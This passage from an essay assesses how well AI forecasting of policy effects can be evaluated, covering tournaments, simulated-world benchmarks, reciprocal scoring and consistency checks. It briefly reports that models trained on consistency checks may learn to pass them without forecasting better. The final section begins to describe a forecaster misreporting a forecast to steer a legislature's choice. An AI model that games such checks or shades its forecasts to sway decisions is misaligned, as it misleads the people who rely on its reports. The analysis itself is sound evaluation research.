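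Eight examples are too few to show what proportion of the thousands of questions are about whether a measure will be taken and what proportion are about what it will do. The organisers' topic categories don't show this either. In FutureSearch's test set BTF-2, Liptay and colleagues class about 23% of the questions as regulatory and policy actions and another 13% as US government and public policy, but they don't report how many questions of each kind there are.

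BTF-2 can include few questions of the second kind because its questions cover only the eleven weeks from 15 October to 31 December 2025. Brazil's lower house approved the circular economy bill on 29 October, which settled the question two months before the period ended. The bill still had to become law, and recyclers and manufacturers would then have needed time to change what they did, so no measurement on 31 December could have shown how much waste the policy prevented.

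Some tournament questions cover outcomes that policies affect, such as inflation, unemployment or deaths in a conflict, but forecasters have to predict only the level of the outcome, not the policy's effect on it. A forecaster can predict next quarter's unemployment rate accurately by noting that it rarely changes much, without knowing whether a new tax credit raised or lowered it. If the credit cut unemployment by 0.1 percentage points and a forecaster believed it had raised it by 0.1, that mistake would put the forecast off by only 0.2 points, which ordinary fluctuations in the data could easily hide.

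Tournament scores are relevant to parts of a policy forecast. The forecast for the American fuel standard was wrong partly because EPA misjudged fuel prices and partly because officials later weakened the requirements. ForecastBench tests how well a system forecasts prices, and questions about what governments will do test how well it predicts official decisions. A system that does badly at both would be a poor choice for forecasting a law's effect, but one that does well at both could still misjudge how people will respond to the law.

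BTF-2 also gives some evidence of how AI misjudges official decisions. On the Brazilian bill, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 gave 30% in one run and 35% in another. It had information about the repeated delays to the vote and the industry's objections, but it gave too little weight to the government's incentive to act before Brazil hosted the upcoming UN climate summit. A more accurate system built by FutureSearch gave 70%. On the Nigerian strike, the agent took the union president's threats largely at face value and gave 72%, but no qualifying strike took place.

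Expert forecasters reviewed 130 questions on which that agent had done badly, either in absolute terms or compared with FutureSearch's better system. They found serious errors of strategic reasoning on 24. On most of the rest, the agent had forecast well but the outcome was surprising. The errors included misreading leaders' incentives, misjudging whether leaders would carry out their stated plans, and relying on past frequencies after something had disrupted the process that produced them. This last error is especially worrying for forecasts of policy effects, because a new law is meant to cause such a disruption. Newer models may make these mistakes less often. The reviewers didn't examine the questions the agent got right, where it may have reasoned just as badly.

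A tournament could include real questions about policy effects if its organizers chose ones that resolve in time. Vivalt did this with trials, but had no human forecasts for comparison. FutureEval already has numerical questions and a team of professionals whose forecasts the bots can't see. Adding thirty trials with results due during the season would give the first comparison of current bots and professionals on measured effects. Like Vivalt's results, and for the same reasons, this comparison would still provide little evidence about forecasts of the effects of national laws.

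### From weeks to years

A good record on questions that settle within weeks is weak evidence of accuracy over years, because some errors are small at first and then grow. For example, a law might have a 2% chance each month of being repealed or seriously weakened, while a forecaster thinks the chance is 1%. On a question about the next month, that forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.0001 (0.01²) worse than that of someone who knows the true chance. Over five years, the true chance is 70% and the forecaster's monthly estimate implies 45%, so the expected penalty is 0.06.

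With the rough threshold of two standard errors, it would take about 3,100 independent one-month questions to tell these two forecasters apart, but only about 54 five-year questions. A tournament with a few hundred one-month questions would therefore show no clear difference between them. Anyone who then relied on the second forecaster to predict a law's effect over five years would greatly overestimate the law's chance of surviving that long.

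Some things, though, are easier to forecast over years than over weeks, because temporary ups and downs cancel out. A forecaster may have no idea whether deaths from smoking will rise next month but be quite sure that they will fall over the next decade. We therefore need evidence from long-range forecasts whose outcomes are now known to tell how accuracy changes with the time horizon, and nearly all of that evidence comes from human forecasters.

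*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997. The experts estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that national borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also declined faster with time on borders, where specialists had no advantage in the shorter forecasts. This suggests that short-range results give some information about longer-range ones, but how much varies by subject. The study used slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, so its results may be too encouraging for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

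The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tests more closely whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer-range questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject experts about events over the following years and decades. The superforecasters had earned that title mainly on questions that resolved in less than a year. On the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, they were about as accurate as the experts, so their short-range record gave them no clear advantage. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given about a 2% chance, and the experts about 9%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad when they did, in July 2025.

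Benjamin Todd found the same pattern when he scored 18 months of forecasts about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors, while AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd it had reached $100 billion by July. These forecasts all depend on one underlying trend, so there are far fewer independent tests than forecasts. Still, they show that a group with an excellent general record can be wrong in the same direction on many questions.

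A much larger study gives a more favourable picture of human forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms, over periods from hours to years. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, though forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. An average over all those periods can hide poor results for the longest ones. Forecasts can also match overall frequencies without distinguishing policies that work from those that don't.

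There is hardly any long-range evidence on current AI systems because they are too new. The Cassi entry that topped the market questions dates from 10 May 2026, so its first one-year forecasts can't settle until May 2027, and its five-year forecasts until 2031. The Institute's parity report gives no separate score for forecasts made a year or more ahead. Systems that entered ForecastBench in 2024 have forecasts that are now at least a year old, but these systems are several generations behind the ones that reached parity.

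The available evidence on how well AI forecasts its own field is discouraging, even over a few months. Alexander writes that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, a famous problem in mathematics, at 5% for the year. AI has since solved one. He adds that some experts see no special problem with forecasts about AI, and one miss at 5% proves little. But for years the misses have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. A forecast of what a law on AI incidents will do by 2031 requires an estimate of how many incidents capable systems would cause without the law. A forecaster that underestimates AI progress would probably get that estimate wrong.

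## Can simulated worlds supply the missing counterfactual?

Simulated worlds can supply the missing counterfactual, but only for policies inside the simulation. A researcher can run a simulated epidemic with a vaccination campaign, run it again without the campaign, and know the same day how many infections the campaign prevented. This makes simulations useful for testing whether AI can forecast effects at all. In the tests so far, AI models have often got the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong.

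### Running the same world again

Lee and colleagues built ForecastBench-Sim on three existing programs: the city-building game Micropolis, the strategy game Freeciv, and Starsim, a model of epidemics. The method has four steps:

1. Run a world to a chosen moment and save its complete state.
2. Give an AI model a written report on that state and its history, and ask for forecasts.
3. Restart from the saved state 1,000 times with different random numbers, and record what happens.
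4. To test a policy, change one thing, restart another 1,000 times, and compare.

Replaying a world reveals the effect and also removes most of the luck from scoring. Suppose an event has a true probability of 30%, and two forecasters say 35% and 40%. If the world runs only once, the worse forecaster gets the better Brier score whenever the event happens, which is 30% of the time. With replays, researchers can score each forecast by its squared distance from the true probability. The scores are then 0.0025 and 0.01, so the better forecaster gets the better (lower) score. With a thousand replays, the standard error of the estimated probability is only about 1.4 percentage points.

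A model also can't have memorised the outcomes of new worlds. But the programs themselves are public, and Lee and colleagues think the models were probably trained on text about them.

### A vaccine with a known effect

The epidemic model comes closest to a policy question. Each simulated region has 5,000 people, and on day 21 a campaign vaccinates 25%, 50% or 90% of them. The vaccine cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%. The AI models had to forecast the number of new infections after day 20. This is a causal forecast because the researchers impose the campaign from outside on a fixed state. The table gives the median number of new infections by day 60 in the slowest and fastest of the four epidemics.

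| | Infected by day 20 | No vaccine | 25% vaccinated | 50% vaccinated | 90% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest epidemic | 431 | 2,824 | 1,383 | 494 | 55 |
| Fastest epidemic | 3,994 | 866 | 656 | 450 | 139 |

Vaccinating half the population prevents about 2,330 infections in the slow epidemic but only about 420 in the fast one, where most people have already had the disease. A forecaster who memorised a typical vaccine effect would be badly wrong about at least one of the two epidemics.

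Lee and colleagues tested 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. All 23 that answered every vaccination question beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This benchmark was easy to beat because it assumed that infections would grow as they had in the other three epidemics without a vaccine. More impressively, 22 of the 23 did better than they would have by reusing their own no-vaccine forecasts. Models that ranked higher on a general index of AI capability also tended to rank higher on accuracy here, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order.

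The models still left a lot of information unused. When there was no vaccine, only 7 of the 24 beat a forecast from textbook epidemic equations, which used nothing but numbers printed in the report.

These scores measure how well a model forecasts infections with the vaccine, not how well it forecasts the number of infections the vaccine prevents. Suppose one forecaster predicts 3,000 new infections in the slow epidemic without a vaccine and 700 if half the people get it. That implies an effect of 2,300, which is almost exactly right. Another predicts 2,000 and 494, which implies an effect of 1,506, far too small. The second forecaster gets the better score because 494 is the true median with the vaccine. To score the effect, the researchers would have to subtract each forecaster's prediction with the vaccine from its prediction without it, then compare the difference with the true effect.

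### Right direction, wrong size

In Freeciv, five civilizations run by the game's own software compete for land, wealth and technology. Lee and colleagues asked each model a question, revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as that a civilization had lost at least three cities, and asked again. Nobody had imposed these events, so the answers are conditional forecasts, but they still test whether a model can work out what follows from a change.

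The researchers tested the models on 400 pairs, each consisting of a question and a fact. In the 185 pairs where the fact shifted the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. Across all 400 pairs, however, the models' average forecast moved by about 17 points, while the true probability moved by about 7. Overall, the models would have scored just as well if they had ignored the facts. They did worst when the fact concerned the quantity being forecast, such as a loss of cities when the question was how many cities the civilization would later have.

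The models' starting forecasts were an even bigger problem. A forecaster who knew the true probability beforehand and then ignored the news would have had an average squared error of 0.015, compared with 0.119 for the models. Poor baselines also caused some of the errors in EPA's forecasts.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, from June 2026, Lee and colleagues did impose changes on Freeciv. They edited saved games to turn a civilization into a republic or to add 500 gold to its treasury. Taking the change into account improved the Brier scores of all nine models, by an average of 0.029 to 0.057 for the new government and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing, its score hardly moved, so that model wasn't just reacting to the wording. But each forecast was scored on a single continuation of the game, so luck could have affected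 the results considerably, and the researchers describe these pilots as demonstrations.

A different team has since scored the effects themselves. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, made eleven kinds of edit to saved Freeciv games, such as destroying a civilization's large cities or making it more aggressive. They took each model's forecast with the edit, subtracted its forecast without the edit, and compared the result with the difference between the two games. Their score for size is

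1 − (sum of the errors in the predicted effects) / (sum of the true effects),

ignoring plus and minus signs in both sums. Perfect forecasts score 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. A model can get every direction right and still score below zero. If the true effects are +2, −4 and +10 and a model predicts +6, −10 and +20, the errors add up to 20 and the effects to 16, so the score is −0.25.

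All eleven models scored below zero in the main test. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at −0.08, and nine of the other ten scored near or below −0.3. Opus 5 got the direction right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models mostly failed by overreacting. They changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits, such as destroying small cities instead of large ones, as for the real edits. Among forecasts with the right direction, 17% to 35% were more than twice the true effect, depending on the model.

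Li, Yu and colleagues compared single games rather than averages over a thousand games, so the measured effects include some luck. They estimate that this noise would limit even an ideal forecaster to a score of about 0.39. The noise can't explain the negative scores, because a model could always have scored 0 by predicting no effect.

### What a yes-or-no score hides

The size of an effect often decides whether a policy is worth adopting. Suppose a law costs $50 million a year, each incident it prevents saves $5 million, and there would be 100 incidents a year without it. Preventing 20% of them saves $100 million and preventing 5% saves $25 million, so only the larger effect justifies the cost. A forecaster asked only whether incidents will fall should answer "yes" in both cases.

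Yes-or-no scores can also rank forecasters in the wrong order. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found this in *Is Capability a Liability?*, which used Freeciv questions about amounts such as a civilization's treasury or territory. More capable models forecast these amounts better at 30 turns ahead (the correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.67) but worse at 210 turns ahead (−0.42). On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, more capable models did better.

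To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. The models were given only the rising part, as a list of unlabelled numbers. Again, more capable models did worse (−0.62). When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models did better (0.61). The researchers conclude that stronger models detect exponential growth and extend it further, which pushes their high quantiles far above where the numbers end up.

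The score on a yes-or-no question barely reflects this mistake. In an invented example, weekly cases fall from 1,000 to 400. One model gives a 60% chance that cases will fall below 1,000, with a 90% quantile of 3,000. Another gives a 70% chance, with a 90% quantile of 50,000. The second model has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.16, but its penalty on the 90% quantile is 4,960, compared with 260 for the first. A hospital that planned for the second model's 90% quantile would prepare for 125 times as many cases as occurred.

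Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real figures for COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, though they chose those cases because growth had ended abruptly. They also found it in American measles records from 1928 to 1962, which they had not chosen for that reason. Telling the models what the numbers measured sometimes helped. When told the country and start date, more capable models became better at forecasting COVID-19 cases, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its median forecasts were still about seven million times too high.

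This warning applies to forecasts of what will happen without a policy, and to policies nobody has announced. A ministry asking about its own bill would at least tell the model that a change is coming. The claim that stronger models do worse is also less certain than the arithmetic behind it. In the later Freeciv test by Lee and colleagues, which used newer models and looked up to 150 turns ahead, more capable models forecast amounts better at every horizon. Regardless of which models do better, a test that doesn't include forecasts of amounts can't show whether a model gets them right.

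### From a game to a law

Simulated worlds rank models in much the same order as some live benchmarks. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 with FutureEval and 0.86 with Prophet Arena, which uses questions from prediction markets, but only 0.37 with a third live benchmark, ForecastBench. Some of this agreement arises because stronger models do better at most things. After an adjustment for general capability, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. Li, Yu and colleagues found correlations of 0.79 to 0.95 with the same three benchmarks, but each was based on only four to six models. These benchmarks don't test forecasts of policy effects, so even perfect agreement with them would be weak evidence that skill with simulated interventions carries over to real laws.

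The measles records provide more direct evidence that an error found in a game can appear in real data. If a model is well calibrated, results should exceed its 75% quantile about a quarter of the time. They exceeded it 56% of the time in Freeciv forecasts made 150 turns ahead and 82% of the time in measles forecasts made 20 weeks ahead. In both cases, the models set their high quantiles too low.

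That is the opposite of what Merrill and colleagues describe, although the two papers share three authors and the same measles records. The findings could be reconciled if models usually aimed too low but occasionally aimed so high that a few forecasts skewed the average, but in Merrill and colleagues' account, the damaging overestimates come in ordinary seasons. The measles comparison shows that models misjudge the range of outcomes in both settings, but until someone resolves the conflict, it doesn't show how to correct them.

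The more basic objection is that simulations leave out much of what makes policies hard to forecast. In the epidemic model, nobody travels or changes their behaviour, and the campaign reaches the planned share of people on the planned day. The report even gives the chance of infection at each contact, which no health ministry knows at the start of an outbreak. The Freeciv reports are less complete, since they omit the map, but a researcher changes a government in the game by editing a file. No legislature weakens the reform, and nobody evades it. EPA's forecasts for locomotives and fuel went wrong because companies and officials behaved unexpectedly. A test in which every policy takes effect as written can't measure whether a forecaster would anticipate such behaviour.

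A designer could add evasion to the simulation, but would have to decide how much. Suppose developers hide 30% of their incidents under a simulated reporting law, but real developers would hide 60%. A forecaster who correctly expects 60% would score worse than one who guesses the designer's figure. Designers also decide how politics works in these games. In the standard version of Freeciv, several personality traits of the computer players had little or no effect and wars rarely ended, so Li, Yu and colleagues rewrote parts of the program.

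Language models could play the citizens, companies and officials instead, but they may not behave enough like people. In *SimBench* (2025), a test of 45 language models on 20 datasets, even the best had limited ability to simulate how groups of people respond. Newer models are probably better. A forecaster might still do well because it ran on the same model as the simulated officials and shared their habits.

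In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) start from real social events and disguise them so that models have to predict what comes next instead of remembering it. Each of the resulting "counterfactual social worlds", as they call them, is a disguised version of something that happened. The benchmark can reduce leakage, but it can't be used to measure a policy's effect because there is no second run in which a government made a different choice.

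Poor results in a game may not carry over to real policies either. In Vivalt's test on real trials, all six models beat a forecast of no effect, whereas none of the eleven models in the main Freeciv test did. One likely reason is that the models have read much more about how people respond to treatments than about how Freeciv's civilizations respond to edits. Li, Yu and colleagues found some support for this when they gave tools and a manual of the game's rules and regular patterns to GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for the size of effects rose from −0.60 to 0.13, and the share of effects whose direction it got right rose from 63% to 76%. A model forecasting the effects of the first law of its kind, such as one on AI incidents, would have no manual and few earlier cases to learn from.

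## Can a forecast be scored when no outcome will ever settle it?

An evaluator can score a forecast that no outcome will ever settle by comparing it with other forecasts. One approach rewards forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Another checks whether a single forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other. Both can produce a score within days, but they can't detect a mistake that all forecasters share, and AI models share many of their mistakes.

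### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs two groups of forecasters with good track records and no contact between the groups. Each person might forecast the number of serious incidents with and without a reporting law. The organiser then pays each forecaster according to how close their forecasts came to the other group's median.

Forecasters who expect other forecasters to be accurate should do best by being accurate themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a stable Schelling point, an answer that people can converge on without talking to each other.

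Honest effort isn't the only equilibrium when forecasters are rewarded for agreeing with each other. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. If all three say 500 million, nobody gains by switching, so honest effort is an equilibrium. But all three saying 0 is also an equilibrium, and it wins the same prize with no work.

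To rule out the lazy answers, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work and that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work too, so all three do it. But if the best available epidemic model is wrong, they can all study it carefully and still agree on the wrong number.

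Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they know. Suppose a forecaster finds an obscure foreign study and changes her estimate of a law's effect from a 10% cut in incidents to a 20% cut. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the other group will find the study. That group's median will be 20% if it does and 10% if it doesn't, so she gets the best expected score by answering 13%, even though her own estimate is 20%.

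Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group has a 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. She should then report almost exactly 20%.

### A test with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tried the method on ten quantities they could look up within a month, such as the oil price and the number of earthquakes on 30 June. They randomly divided 1,284 people from an online survey platform into three groups. One group could win $100 prizes for accuracy, a condition the researchers called Brier scoring. Another could win them for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third entered a lottery that ignored accuracy.

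The table gives the median person's error. Errors are scaled so that the lottery group has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and lower is better.

| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters (17 people) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

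On central forecasts, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring, and both clearly beat the lottery. But each group had a standard error of about 0.05, so the true gap between reciprocal and Brier scoring could be about 0.15, most of the 0.18 by which reciprocal scoring beat the lottery.

The Brier group did better than the reciprocal group across all five percentiles (p = 0.03), but the scoring formula may explain some of the difference. Karger and colleagues squared the distance between each percentile and the outcome, which isn't a proper scoring rule because a forecaster would get the best expected score by giving the same number for all five percentiles. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two, so the formula favoured the Brier group whether or not its forecasters reported their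 ranges more honestly.

The experiment also didn't test the hardest part of the method, when two groups have only each other to predict. The superforecasters' own prizes depended on the real outcomes, so the people predicting the superforecasters had a target tied to the truth. The results do show that people will work as hard to predict experts as to predict events.

### Thirteen policies without answers

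Karger and colleagues tested two such groups in August 2020, each a team of a dozen people with excellent forecasting records. They asked the forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020, and then how many would die if the government immediately imposed each of eleven policies or two bundles of policies. The exercise lasted two weeks. Forecasters worked alone for the first four days and could then talk to their own team. Their bonuses depended on how close they came to the other team's medians.

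The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their estimates of how many lives each policy would save are harder to report, because the paper supports two sets of figures.

| Policy | Difference between the median forecasts | Median estimate of lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle (mask mandate, free masks, stay-at-home order) | 48,812 | 48,000 |
| Stay-at-home order for three weeks | 35,000 | 27,500 |
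| Federal mask mandate | 30,000 | 20,750 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 23,900 | 22,250 |
| Federal contact tracing | 18,300 | 8,500 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 15,000 | 0 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 12,000 | 7,500 |

The middle column shows the median forecast of deaths without the policy minus the median forecast with it. The last column apparently shows the median of the differences between each person's two forecasts. The vaccine prize is forecast to save 15,000 lives or none, depending on the method. The bonuses depended on forecasts of total deaths, so nobody had a direct incentive to predict the other team's estimate of a policy's effect. An organiser who wants to know the effect should ask forecasters to estimate it and score those estimates directly.

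Some of the estimates look sensible. For example, the forecasters expected the short-term bundle to save fewer lives than the combined total for its three parts used separately, because masks do less good when people stay at home. But agreement between the teams is weak evidence that they were right, since both could read the same epidemic models and news.

The forecasts of total deaths could be checked against the actual numbers, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 285,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but about 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Anyone whose forecast was close to the other team's median would still have earned a good bonus. Forecasters who expected too few deaths probably also underestimated how many deaths a policy could prevent.

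Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking of policies with later research. A study of 114 European areas also found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and other studies found weak evidence for contact tracing. However, several studies found little support for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy. The order in the tournament was stricter than most real American ones, so these studies don't show whether the forecasters were right. The studies also can't confirm the size of any estimated effect, because they measured different versions of the policies and often different outcomes.

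In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at 15%. Their most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if their own team's median was wrong. Moving a forecast toward the team's median is a reasonable way to win the bonus, but it makes the forecasts more alike than the forecasters' actual beliefs.

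*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores for even longer-range questions. Using both at least lets an organiser find out whether the panellists forecast well on questions that can be resolved.

### Surprising answers and last words

Reciprocal scoring belongs to a family of methods called peer prediction, which score people against one another's reports. Bayesian truth serum, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. An answer earns

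ln(actual share / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a geometric average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of experts say that a law works, but the experts predicted 20%. Each person who said so earns ln(1.5), or 0.41. The other 70% gave an answer that was less common than predicted, so they lose 0.13. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the law works will expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, and so will expect to score best by answering honestly. The proof assumes many respondents who start with the same beliefs. Karger and colleagues cite research in which the method made people more honest in online surveys, but an honest opinion about a law can still be wrong.

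Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market for questions such as whether a policy had a certain effect. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome. If it is r, a forecaster who moved the probability from p to q earns

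r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

A forecaster who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if the market closes at 70% and loses 0.16 if it closes at 30%. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because too little new information arrives after them to judge their forecasts fairly.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium if enough informed people come between each forecaster and the final one. Everyone can still agree to repeat the same number, but they earn nothing for it because nobody has improved on the previous forecast. In the game with Anna, Bob and Charlie, they would have won the full prize.

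The proof assumes that forecasters' evidence is independent once the truth is known. If ten people rely on the same flawed study, the tenth cannot correct the first nine, and the final forecast repeats the flaw. Srinivasan and colleagues leave tests of their market to future work and report that earlier tests of peer prediction had mixed results.

### A sure profit of six dollars

Consistency checks need only one forecaster. In an invented example, an AI gives a reporting law a 40% chance of passing. It gives a major incident a 30% chance if the law passes, a 50% chance if it fails, and a 48% chance overall. The overall figure should be 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 50%, or 42%. If the AI would bet at its own odds, someone could make these four bets against it:

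| Bet | Law passes, incident | Law passes, no incident | Law fails, incident | Law fails, no incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, for $48, a ticket that pays $100 if there is an incident | −$52 | +$48 | −$52 | +$48 |
| Buy, for $30, the same ticket with a refund if the law fails | +$70 | −$30 | $0 | $0 |
| Buy, for $50, the same ticket with a refund if the law passes | $0 | $0 | +$50 | −$50 |
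| Sell, for $8, a ticket that pays $20 if the law passes | −$12 | −$12 | +$8 | +$8 |
| Total | +$6 | +$6 | +$6 | +$6 |

The AI loses $6 whatever happens, so at least one of its four probabilities must be wrong. The check can't tell which one.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used guaranteed profits like this to score models on ten kinds of check. A model failed a check if its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the kind of check in the example 47% of the time on questions from forecasting platforms.

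More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but the relationship depended on which consistency check was used. One check compares the chance that two events both happen with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Across models, failures on this check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the check in the example, the correlations were only 0.20 and −0.11. Some of the stronger correlations probably arose because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

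When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, its accuracy did not reliably improve. They warn that a model trained to pass consistency checks might learn to do so without forecasting any better. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. Training models on real outcomes may be more promising. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites research in which this also made models more consistent, although consistency was not the aim.

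Newer models do well on simple consistency checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on tests such as giving bitcoin at least as high a chance of exceeding $200,000 as of exceeding $220,000. But *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) still finds that guaranteed profits from betting against a model's forecasts are common and often sizable, and that they are larger when the questions have many logical connections. Policy forecasts usually have many such connections, since a set of them may cover several bills, dates and outcomes.

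A policy forecast can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. The conditional forecasts that made the helpful incident law look harmful would pass the consistency check, so an evaluator who wants to know a law's effect should check causal forecasts instead.

### When the panel consists of AI models

A panel of AI models would be much cheaper than two teams of superforecasters, but agreement among models is weaker evidence. Models are trained on much of the same text, so they can make the same mistake without any contact. Suppose the invented law's true effect is a 5% cut in incidents, but two panels of models trained on the same optimistic official analyses both estimate a 20% cut. Reciprocal scoring would then give a perfect score to a forecast of 20% and a squared error of 225 to the correct forecast of 5%.

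Questions with known answers give the clearest measure of shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among hundreds of models, almost every pair chose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance. The more accurate models shared more errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

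*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If that figure measured only shared mistakes, the three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand such models to about 1.3.

Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so a surprise counts as an error for everyone. If an event has a true chance of 30% and two perfect forecasters both give it 30%, both will be off by 0.7 when it happens. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, because surprises should mostly cancel out over 568 questions. Models can lean the same way on other subjects too. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that their errors in live trading calls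 were too optimistic.

Choosing models from different companies helps only if their forecasts differ. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 tournament questions. On a scale where perfect foresight scores 100, removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from the best team lowered its score by less than 0.1 points, because the other model gave similar forecasts. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. The test was small and has no margins of error, so the order of these contributions is more reliable than their size.

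An evaluator could give more weight to models whose errors are more independent of other models' errors. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) did this with 15 models that answered from memory. On 94 questions that settled after every model's training cutoff, a simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than always answering 50%. A formula with weights fitted to 160 earlier questions scored 0.241. Its weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on how accurate the model was, and nine of the 15 models got negative weights.

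The formula learned those weights from outcomes, but hardly any outcomes are available for policy effects, and weights from election or technology questions may not carry over. A panel of models might share few errors about elections but all overestimate the benefits of regulation because they were trained on the same agency forecasts.

The assumption that forecasters will put in effort may also not hold for AI. Human superforecasters have reputations to protect, so it is plausible that someone like Anna will do the work. If two panels consist of copies of one model, each copy can predict the others well from its own first guess, and further research may not improve its score. Human panels can have this problem to some extent too, since their members may all consult the same models. Spiro found no clear influence of ChatGPT on human forecasts for 179 questions that were open when it appeared,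 but the test would probably have missed a small effect.

Researchers could measure how much these problems matter by repeating the 2021 experiment with AI. Two panels would forecast the results of randomised trials due to be published soon, and each would try to predict the other's median. The reward would not depend on the trial results. Once the results came out, the researchers could count how often the panels had agreed on a wrong answer and check whether adding people or a differently trained model made that less common.

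## Does scoring stay honest when the forecast influences the decision?

Scoring can reward dishonesty once a forecast influences the decision. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecasts don't determine which of them the evaluator can later score. When a legislature adopts the policy with the better forecast, nobody can score the forecast for the policy it rejects, so a forecaster may gain by steering the choice. Most remedies require a government to leave part of the decision to chance or give up some of the information it wanted.

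### A lie that improves the score

Suppose a legislature is choosing between two policies. A forecaster knows that policy A has a 60% chance of succeeding and policy B a 10% chance. The legislature adopts the policy with the higher forecast chance of success and later gives that forecast a Brier score.

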